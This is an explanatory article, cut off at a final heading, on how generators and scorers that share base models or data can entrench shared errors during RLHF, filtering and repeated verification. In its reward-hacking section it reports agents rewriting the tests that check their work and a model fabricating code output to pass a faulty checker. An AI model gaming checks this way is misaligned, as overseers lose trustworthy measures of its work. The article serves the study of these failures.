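# Feedback loops between generators and scorers that share latent assumptions

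## Generators, scorers and what they can share

A generator is a machine-learning model that produces outputs, such as text, images or molecules. A scorer is a model that rates those outputs. Developers pair the two because human ratings are slow and expensive, whereas a scorer can rate outputs throughout a training run. The scores determine which outputs reach users or how the generator changes. When the scores change the generator and the scorer then rates its new outputs, the pipeline is a closed loop.

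Developers often build the generator and the scorer from the same pretrained model or the same data. A scorer built this way may miss the generator's most typical errors, or even give them higher scores, and training can then make those errors more common.

Scorers go by several names. A reward model learns from preference data to give each output a number. A judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. A verifier accepts or rejects an answer as correct, and an evaluation metric measures a system's quality. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and metrics do the same job, since both score the quality of generated content, even though the two research communities rarely cite each other.

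### How a reward model learns

The best-known use of a scorer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. According to the book, they collect preferences because both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

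Each item of preference data contains a prompt x, two responses and a record of which response the rater chose. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the reward model's scores r into a probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same amount to both scores therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, as long as that amount depends only on the prompt.

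The resulting scorer predicts human preferences only roughly. Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report, shows that the helpfulness reward model picked the response raters preferred in 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness test pairs, and in 80.7% of the pairs where raters had found one response significantly better.

### Selecting outputs and training on scores

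The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues give a limit on how far this can shift the outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

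Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains the generator on the highest-scoring samples. The *Llama 2* team sampled several answers to each prompt from its latest chat model, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on it and repeated the cycle. One version trained only on the best samples from its predecessor became worse at writing rhyming poems, and the team then added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions. A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can replace the reward model. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes an optional loop that samples answers to unlabelled problems, keeps those the verifier accepts and fine-tunes the model on them. In any such loop, a wrong answer that passes the check becomes a training example.

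Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. The generator, which in this setting is known as the policy π, changes so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets its weight. The *Llama 2* team used a β of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. They found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, where the score rises without a matching rise in quality.

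Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again with a starting model as the reference point. A scorer may still have chosen the preferred responses. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses to each instruction, had a large language model pick the better one, and trained a smaller model on those picks.

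In large-scale pipelines, the reward model usually stays fixed during reinforcement learning, which makes it a frozen scorer. Meta's team instead collected new human preferences on its latest models before each round of tuning, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once outputs no longer resemble its training data. These human judgments are a form of ground truth, a check that depends on neither the generator nor the reward model.

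### The ladder of sharing

A generator and its scorer can have anything in common from every parameter down to a few thousand training examples.

Sharing is most complete when one set of weights both generates and scores. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter model as both "player" and "referee", using a mixture of preference pairs, open-ended instructions and reasoning problems with checkable answers. It beat a baseline with a separate reward model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following (44.84 against 42.24), and on a composite of reasoning tests (35.66 against 32.66). It also outscored the dedicated reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark for scorers (85.15 against 83.55). AlpacaEval relies on a language-model judge, so the reasoning and RewardBench results are better evidence that complete sharing can help. Self-rewarding training, in which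 a model learns from its own judgments of its answers, also uses one set of weights for both jobs.

At the next level down, the generator and scorer share a backbone, the large body of the network that turns text into internal representations. They have separate heads, the small final layers that turn those representations into words or scores. Hydra-RLHF, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) introduced to save memory, has one head that predicts the next token and another that outputs a reward. The verifier in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) runs on the generator's own frozen backbone and adds a small head and an adapter, together about 1% of the backbone's size. *HSRM* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n selection, using a scorer that reads the generator's internal states at the end of each reasoning step instead of rereading the text. This is attractive because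 the generator has already computed these representations, and they may hold information about an answer's correctness that the text does not show.

More commonly, the generator and scorer are separate models that start from the same base model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the usual way to build the scorer, which is to replace the word-predicting layers of the fine-tuned language model with a single numerical output. The *Llama 2* team started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints because a reward model that lacked the chat model's knowledge could favour hallucinations (fluent fabrications). This reasoning is sound for facts that the base model has learned. A shared starting point offers no protection where the base model is wrong, because both copies inherit its mistakes, along with any value leanings it has.

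Models in the same family share architecture, data or ancestry without being copies. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on scores from a 32-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The standard training method raised the small model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 2.8% to 7.5%, as judged by GPT-6-Luna-Max, a model from another developer. On this measure, using a reward model from the same family did not prevent real gains.

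Two models can also share training data without sharing weights. In their summarisation experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues used a publicly available T5 model as the policy and T5 networks they had pretrained from scratch as the reward models. Both were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

A generator and a scorer may share only preference data. For a dialogue task, the same team split one preference dataset in half. They trained a PaLM 2 policy on the preferred responses in one half and T5 reward models on the comparisons in the other, so two unrelated base models learned the preferences of the same raters. Other fine-tuning data can also overlap. In *UMM-RM* (2025), the policy and the reward models first train on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples.

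At the lowest level, the generator and scorer are linked by the output of a common teacher, a stronger model whose text serves as training data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned the much smaller Mistral-7B on the answers and then used GPT-4o as the judge. The scorer in this case is the teacher, but it could also be another model trained on the teacher's output.

The rungs are ordered by how much the two models have in common by construction, but this order is a poor guide to how biased the scorer will be. Li and colleagues measured how much the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded that student's average win rate across two judges. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges, the excess was 23.6%, although the students shared no weights with either model. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8%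 when they were from different series in the same families. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the pair, the excess was close to zero.

### Latent assumptions and shared blind spots

A latent assumption is an unstated regularity that a model treats as given because of its pretraining, architecture or data. Suppose that many web pages repeat the false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. A generator and a scorer trained on those pages may both learn the belief without any developer specifying it. The generator may then state it as fact, and the scorer may give that answer a high score, perhaps higher than the correct answer, which is rarer in its training text.

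This is a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the generator tends to make and the scorer tends to accept. Both tendencies are necessary, because selection and training will work against the claim about the Wall if the scorer rejects it, and the scorer's gap in knowledge does no harm yet if the generator never makes the claim. A person with a reference book would catch the error at once.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect of a shared backbone. Let q be the probability that a model fine-tuned from a given backbone gets a particular question wrong. Two models fine-tuned independently from the same backbone are both wrong with probability E[q²], averaged over the backbones that pretraining might have produced. Two models with independent backbones are both wrong with probability (E[q])², which is never larger. If q is 90% for half of the possible backbones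 and 10% for the other half, the probability that both models are wrong is 41% with a shared backbone and 25% with independent ones. Rerunning the fine-tuning generally cannot fix errors that come from the backbone. The formula describes models that answer the same question, so it applies to a generator and a scorer only to the extent that the scorer's verdict draws on the same knowledge as the generator's answer.

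Scorers also accept false answers for reasons unrelated to shared beliefs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language-model judges often mark fluent falsehoods as correct, and that reward models inherit human raters' preference for confident answers. Comparing the scorer with one of different origin and similar accuracy therefore gives much better evidence of the cause than a single accepted falsehood does.

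### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims about generators and scorers are easy to confuse. The first is that two models share errors, meaning they go wrong on the same inputs more often than expected from their accuracy alone. The second is that a scorer favours related outputs, giving them higher scores than their quality warrants. The third is that training amplifies the shared errors, making them more frequent in the generator's outputs.

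A scorer can share a generator's errors without favouring its outputs. Two models may give the same wrong answer when each has to produce one, yet either may recognise the mistake when that answer is compared with a correct one. RLHF relies on this gap between recognising a good answer and writing one. A scorer may also favour a generator's outputs for reasons unrelated to shared errors. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite responses to remove their characteristic style or format while keeping the content, the bias shrank for the two pairs of judges that had shown it most strongly. Much of what those judges rewarded was therefore style or format, which can accompany a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

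A scorer's favour towards a generator that shares its assumptions is also hard to isolate once the generator has been trained against that scorer. The *Llama 2* team compared its chat models with ChatGPT, using first its own reward models and then GPT-4 as judges. Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4, though its latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. The team warned that its reward model might favour its own chat model. But the chat model had also been trained against Meta's reward models, which can inflate its scores regardless of what the two models have in common.

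A scorer can favour a related generator without amplifying its errors. Suppose the scorer adds one point to every output of that generator. A leaderboard that compares several generators will then overrate it. But best-of-n selection compares the generator's outputs only with one another, so the extra point cancels, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the reinforcement-learning objective, the point adds the same constant whatever the policy does. Training amplifies an error only if the scorer ranks outputs that contain the error above better outputs from the same generator. A scorer that gives both the same score neither amplifies nor corrects the error.

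### How the loop differs from ordinary reward hacking

An error can grow during training even when the generator and scorer share no assumptions, so its growth is not evidence of sharing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines reward hacking through the gap between the true objective and the proxy that stands in for it: optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the objective. This can happen with any imperfect scorer. Gehrmann recalls that early text generators learned to produce high-scoring but non-fluent language when trained on metrics that counted the words an output had in common with a reference text. Those metrics were formulas, so they had no pretraining in common with the generators. The survey also covers agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, which can happen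 without a learned scorer.

Generators can exploit neural scorers from a different model family in the same way. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, a PaLM 2 policy trained against T5 reward models began to format its answers as lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists with each of three of the five reward models, and with all five combined. PaLM 2 and T5 are different base models, although their pretraining text probably overlaps somewhat.

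A blind spot shared by the generator and scorer involves errors that the starting model already makes often. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, the policy has to find outputs that the scorer overrates, and the starting model may produce these rarely or never. The KL penalty makes those outputs harder to reach because it penalizes departures from the starting model. It does little to discourage shared errors, and it can even preserve them, since it also penalizes departures that would correct them.

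Sharing can also disable the common safeguard of checking the policy with a second scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated one another's top choices, compared with reward models from a different run. Wang and colleagues propose, as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, that generators and scorers that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Testing this requires changing the scorer's origin while keeping the generator and training method fixed, using scorers that start out equally accurate.

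## Theory: how a shared error is selected and amplified

Two small models illustrate how fast training can amplify an error that the scorer favours, and what the speed depends on. Both use invented numbers and leave out most of what happens in a real training run.

### Filtering and retraining

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability a. A verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The developers discard what the verifier rejects and retrain the generator on the rest. Among the accepted answers, the share of right ones is

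a′ = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

The difference a′ − a is the verifier gain. If the retrained generator reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, a′ is also its new accuracy. The formula becomes simpler when written in odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

a′ / (1 − a′) = (t / f) · a / (1 − a)

If the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, each round multiplies the odds of being right by t/f, and k rounds multiply them by (t/f)^k. Accuracy rises if t is greater than f, but falls further with each round if f is greater.

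Suppose the generator and verifier share a blind spot that covers 10% of the questions. On these questions the verifier accepts 50% of right answers (t) and 90% of wrong ones (f), so t/f is 0.56. On the other 90% of questions it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so t/f is 4.5. The generator starts at 50% accuracy on both kinds.

| Round | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, blind questions | Average accuracy | Acceptance, blind questions |
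|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 35.7% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 14.6% | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 8.7% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |

After five rounds the generator is right about 90% of the time overall but only 5% of the time on the blind questions, and the verifier accepts more of its answers to those questions than it did at the start. Measuring average accuracy against ground truth would barely reveal the damage, because the average falls by only 0.2 points after round four. The verifier's overall error rates at the start don't reveal the problem either, since it accepts 86% of all right answers and 27% of all wrong ones.

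Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same boundary for a common training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their analysis gives

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)², where J = t − f

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and its validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. In the filtering example, J is 0.59 over all questions but −0.4 on the blind ones, so anyone who looked only at the overall figure would wrongly expect success on the blind questions.

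Two verifiers with the same J can have different effects in the filtering model. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds by 2.5. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the factor is only 1.6, so false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports the same pattern from the Python experiments. At J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

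### Where the filtering model is too simple

The filtering model assumes that t and f stay constant, that the generator copies the accepted answers exactly, and that nothing it learns on one question affects its answers to another. All three assumptions fail in real training.

The filtered distribution keeps the base model's relative preferences among valid outputs and drops everything else. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent this distribution exactly. If it can't and the KL penalty is weak, training tends to concentrate on a few valid outputs. "Valid" here means accepted, so on a blind question those outputs may well be wrong.

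What a generator learns from one question also affects its answers to others, and this can protect it from scoring errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, so that wrong answers earned credit and right ones did not. Under the filtering model, accuracy on those questions would fall to zero. Yet the generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. What it learned from the correctly scored questions evidently outweighed what it learned from the reversed ones.

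A blind spot may be harder to outweigh because its questions can share a topic or misconception and so push the policy in the same direction. The survey's closest evidence is a study that used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random reward errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

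A false acceptance can also do much more damage when the behaviour it rewards spreads. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect checker of decimal sums. Moderate random errors and most systematic false rejections only delayed learning. For example, when the checker rejected correct answers in English, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese. Systematic false acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When it accepted every response containing "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

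The filtering model cannot produce this collapse. The faulty checker still accepted every right answer (t = 1), so under that model their share should never have fallen. But a policy learns behaviors that carry over from one sum to the next. Fake code passed every time, whereas actual arithmetic passed only when the result was correct, about one time in five at the start.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how often the starting model already used the phrase and on whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. A phrase that came with bad answers led to collapse if it was common and faded away if it was rare. The errors in a shared blind spot are also common from the start, so they resemble the phrases that led to collapse. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step mostly repaired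 the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

A scorer's false acceptances need not spread if the accepted errors share no pattern. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one version using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, and another using roughly a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the version trained on the extra tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

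The original tests did reward real bugs, as Zhang's audit of all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs found that about 48% were actually wrong, while the rest reflected faults in the tests. But the rate of false acceptance stayed flat throughout training, and the untrained base model already produced the same wrong outputs. The filtering model predicts this for tests that pass nearly every correct program, because right and wrong programs that both pass earn the same reward. In the largest category of false acceptances, all 55 programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating, so there was no general trick to learn. The result covers small models and short training runs.

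No general theory yet connects these cases. Gupta and Joshi call this the field's largest gap, since the mathematics of GRPO covers random errors but there is no equivalent for errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

### A scorer that shares the generator's preferences

Filtering takes the verifier's errors as given. The second model supplies a reason for them, which is that the scorer gives credit to an answer for being probable under the generator. Write the score as

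s(x, y) = r(x, y) + c · log π₀(y | x)

where r is the true reward, π₀ is the starting generator and c is the strength of the shared preference. The reinforcement-learning objective, average score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, has a known optimum: each output's starting probability multiplied by exp(s/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Substituting the score gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

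The true reward has its intended effect, but the shared preference raises the starting distribution to a power greater than 1, which makes probable answers even more probable. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats such products as pooled opinions, with the generator and the reward model as weighted experts. When c is above zero, the pool counts the generator's opinion twice, once directly and once through the scorer.

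Consider a question with one wrong and one right answer. Let L be the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong answer, and let d be the right answer's lead in true reward. Training to the optimum changes L to

L′ = (1 + c/β)L − d/β

The wrong answer therefore gains whenever cL is greater than d, meaning that the generator's initial lean towards it, multiplied by the scorer's share in that lean, exceeds the true difference in quality. The KL penalty weight β does not appear in this condition, so a heavier penalty slows the error's growth but cannot turn it into decline.

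Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from it. The change in L over several rounds then depends on whether the scorer changes. A frozen scorer keeps using the original π₀, so L grows by (cL₀ − d)/β each round, where L₀ is the starting value of L. A scorer rebuilt each round from the latest generator uses the latest probabilities, so the formula for L′ applies to the current L, and the gap between L and the threshold d/c grows by a factor of 1 + c/β per round.

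When c = β = 1, d = 0.3 and the generator starts out giving the wrong answer 60% of the time, a scorer recomputed each round raises that share to 62.5%, 67%, 76% and then 88% over four rounds. A frozen scorer raises it to 62.5%, 65%, 67% and then 70%. If the KL penalty also stays tied to the original model, as in a single long training run, the share stops rising at 62.5%.

The same loop can also correct an error if the initial share of wrong answers is below a threshold, which is 57.4% with these settings. With the recomputed scorer, a generator that starts at 55% wrong falls to 22% after four rounds, because the true reward at first outweighs the shared preference for the wrong answer, and that preference then shifts to reinforce the right answer. If the right answer starts out more probable, both parts of the score favour it from the first round. Shared assumptions can therefore speed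 up learning where the base model is mostly right and entrench errors where it is clearly wrong.

One way to tell these situations apart is the "self-reward gap" in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is the average log-probability of a model's correct responses minus that of its incorrect ones. Even when the gap is positive on average, incorrect responses can be more probable than correct ones on individual questions.

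*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) tested the extreme case in which the true reward is removed, leaving only the base model's log-probability. For 3-billion-parameter models, drawing sharpened samples without retraining could compete with reinforcement learning on true task rewards. Using the log-probability as the reward in reinforcement learning was highly unstable. Rewards for agreeing with the majority of a model's own answers also depend on the probabilities the model already assigns.

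A scorer can acquire such a preference without sharing any weights with the generator. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that human annotators systematically favour familiar text, and models this "typicality bias" as a log-probability term added to the true reward. A reward model that fitted the annotators' choices perfectly would still learn the bias. A positive c is therefore not by itself evidence that the scorer and generator share a base model.

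The two-answer model assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that c and d never change. It also treats each answer as a single output, although a real answer can be worded in many ways. The probability of a full response depends on its length and phrasing as well as on what it asserts, so a scorer that uses this probability may reward bland prose more than a shared false belief.

### Repeated checks

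A system might try to catch more errors by returning an answer only if k checks all accept it. If each check independently let through 30% of errors, five checks together would let through about 0.2%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes checks that share blind spots. Let α be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular error. Obvious errors have a low α, while others have an α close to 1. An error passes k checks with probability α^k, so the share of errors that gets through is E[α^k], averaged over the generator's errors. Independent checks would let through (E[α])^k, which is never larger.

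Suppose the verifier accepts three-quarters of the errors with probability 0.1 and the remaining quarter with probability 0.9. The average is still 30%. But two checks let through 21% of the errors, where independence would predict 9%, and five let through 15% instead of 0.2%. The early checks remove the obvious errors, so most of the errors that reach the later checks are ones that fool the verifier.

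In Han's main example, answers are right half the time before verification. The verifier accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong answers. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table gives the percentage of returned answers that are right.

| Checks | If checks were independent | With correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
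| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times what independence would suggest. Reliability still approaches 100% in this example, though slowly. It cannot do so if the verifier always accepts some errors. If these make up a share b of all errors, and a is the share of answers that are right before any checking, reliability can never exceed

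a / (a + (1 − a)b)

With a = 50% and b = 10%, the ceiling is 91%, however many checks the system runs. A closed loop can meet the same limit even if no one set up repeated checks, because k rounds of filtering and retraining multiply the odds on a single question by (t/f)^k, just as k checks on one answer do.

Extra checks can reduce reliability, because real verifiers also reject some right answers. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of errors on average. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and drops to 62.3% after twenty. In this example, right answers that pass nearly every time are rarer than errors that do, so a long series of checks eliminates right answers faster than it eliminates the errors that are hardest to detect.

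Han tested the formulas on synthetic data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and real systems may have a different one. Estimating it takes only two verdicts on each of many known errors from the generator in question. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. With five verdicts per error, Han could hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, and the difference became clear only with fifty. Han recommends a verifier from another model family, or one that uses outside evidence, over more checks of the same kind. The formulas describe checks with shared blind spots, so they do not show how much such a verifier would help.

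### Earlier work on coincident errors

Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write separate programs to one specification, and the system adopts the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) replaced that assumption with a model of coincident errors. The model has the same form as the shared-backbone formula in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, except that θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, varies with the input's difficulty. Two programs fail together at a rate of E[θ²], which exceeds (E[θ])² by the variance of θ, even if their programmers never communicate. Han's E[α^k] has the same structure, but the variation is in how easily errors fool a verifier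 rather than in how difficult inputs are.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different programs for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals warranted launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and was then run on one million further inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the 27 programs' individual failure rates imply only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

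About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults appeared in programs from different universities, so they did not come from one set of lecturers. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones, which is the same selection effect as in Han's repeated checks.

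Knight and Leveson's experiment used small programs and a single problem, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Its supporters criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, adds that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. The issue is current again because language models make it easy to produce additional versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. Versions written by one model may have more faults in common than those written by the experiment's 27 students.

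Machine learning has its own version of the independence condition. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced co-training, in which two classifiers learn from different views of the same examples and label new examples for each other. In their main application, sorting web pages, one classifier used the words on a page and the other used the words in links to it.

Co-training theory requires that each view (the words on a page, or the words in links to it) be enough to identify the correct label, and that the two views be independent once that label is known. The pages that the link classifier mislabels are then essentially random to the page classifier, so the mistakes act as noise that enough data can average out. If both classifiers relied on the same misleading words, each would confirm the other's mistakes, and both would learn a consistent error. A generator and scorer with a common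 base model are closer to this case, since they process the same text through similar representations.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Many scoring errors make no difference to training, and a few improve it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the group of algorithms that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their analysis, where outputs have no features in common, training changes an output's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

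π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. An output becomes more likely only if it scores above average, and it has little influence if the policy rarely produces it.

Two kinds of scoring error are therefore benign. The first is a wrong score that is still below the starting policy's average score. Training generally doesn't make such an output more likely, which does no damage unless the output was the best one. The second is a wrong score for an output that the starting policy almost never produces, which has a negligible effect within a limited training time.

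A scorer's error is beneficial if it keeps the policy from stalling at a mediocre output. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the starting policy produces the mediocre output far more often than the best one, training on the true rewards first makes the mediocre output more likely and then stalls there. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output's starting probability is low enough but above zero.

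A bad output can do harm even with a middling score, though reward hacking is the more familiar problem. If the output scores above the policy's average and starts out more common than the best output, the policy can stall around it for a long time.

The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. Experiments with real language models partly support their conclusions. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

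The team also adjusted the standard accuracy measure for reward models to ignore errors likely to be benign. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted better than the standard one how much a policy would improve, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4. Accounting for errors that are harmless in theory therefore still does not reliably identify which reward model will train a good policy.

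A shared blind spot is unlikely to be benign under this classification. The generator makes the error often, so the exemption for rare outputs does not apply, and a scorer that accepts the error will usually score it above average. An error is beneficial only when the scorer underrates something the generator produces often. A scorer that favours the generator's most probable outputs overrates them instead, and can keep the policy at a mediocre answer that training on the true reward would eventually have moved it past.

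## Experiments that change the base model of the scorer

The theory doesn't determine how much of a scorer's bias comes from its base model. To measure this, researchers have to change the base model while keeping the preference data and training method the same. Several teams have done this with reward models for text, and the same question arises for reward models built on image generators.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

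Exhaustive token search finds the answers a reward model scores highest, without anyone having to guess which ones to try. Researchers ask a question that one word can answer, and the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary (words and word fragments) as the whole reply. Brian Christian and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and ran it on ten leading open reward models. The choice of base model explained about 27% of the variation in how the models' rankings differed. The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

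Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this contrast was part of a wider pattern. They used the same ten models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a dictionary from psychology to find words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and for communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "friends").

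The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to the "best thing" questions, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" questions. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would do so whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens, averaging 3.7 against 2.3, compared with 5 against 0 for the Gemma-based models.

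A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. The two groups of models differed in their use of words for authority, loyalty and sanctity, but the difference was the same for the best thing and the worst thing. That looks more like a tendency to use certain words than a difference in values.

Public reward models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, for example, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The team therefore looked for the same pattern in the base models. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher by log-probability and Gemma 2 2B ranked communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

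The team also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. The previous section gave the optimum of reinforcement learning as the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(s/β). Solving that formula for the score gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

s(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Christian and colleagues weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities to keep tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the ranking. Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies shared, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

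These reward models therefore behave as if their scores included some of the log-probability term from the previous section, c · log π₀. The match between scores and probabilities does not show that one causes the other, but retraining the reward models tests this more directly.

### Retraining on identical data

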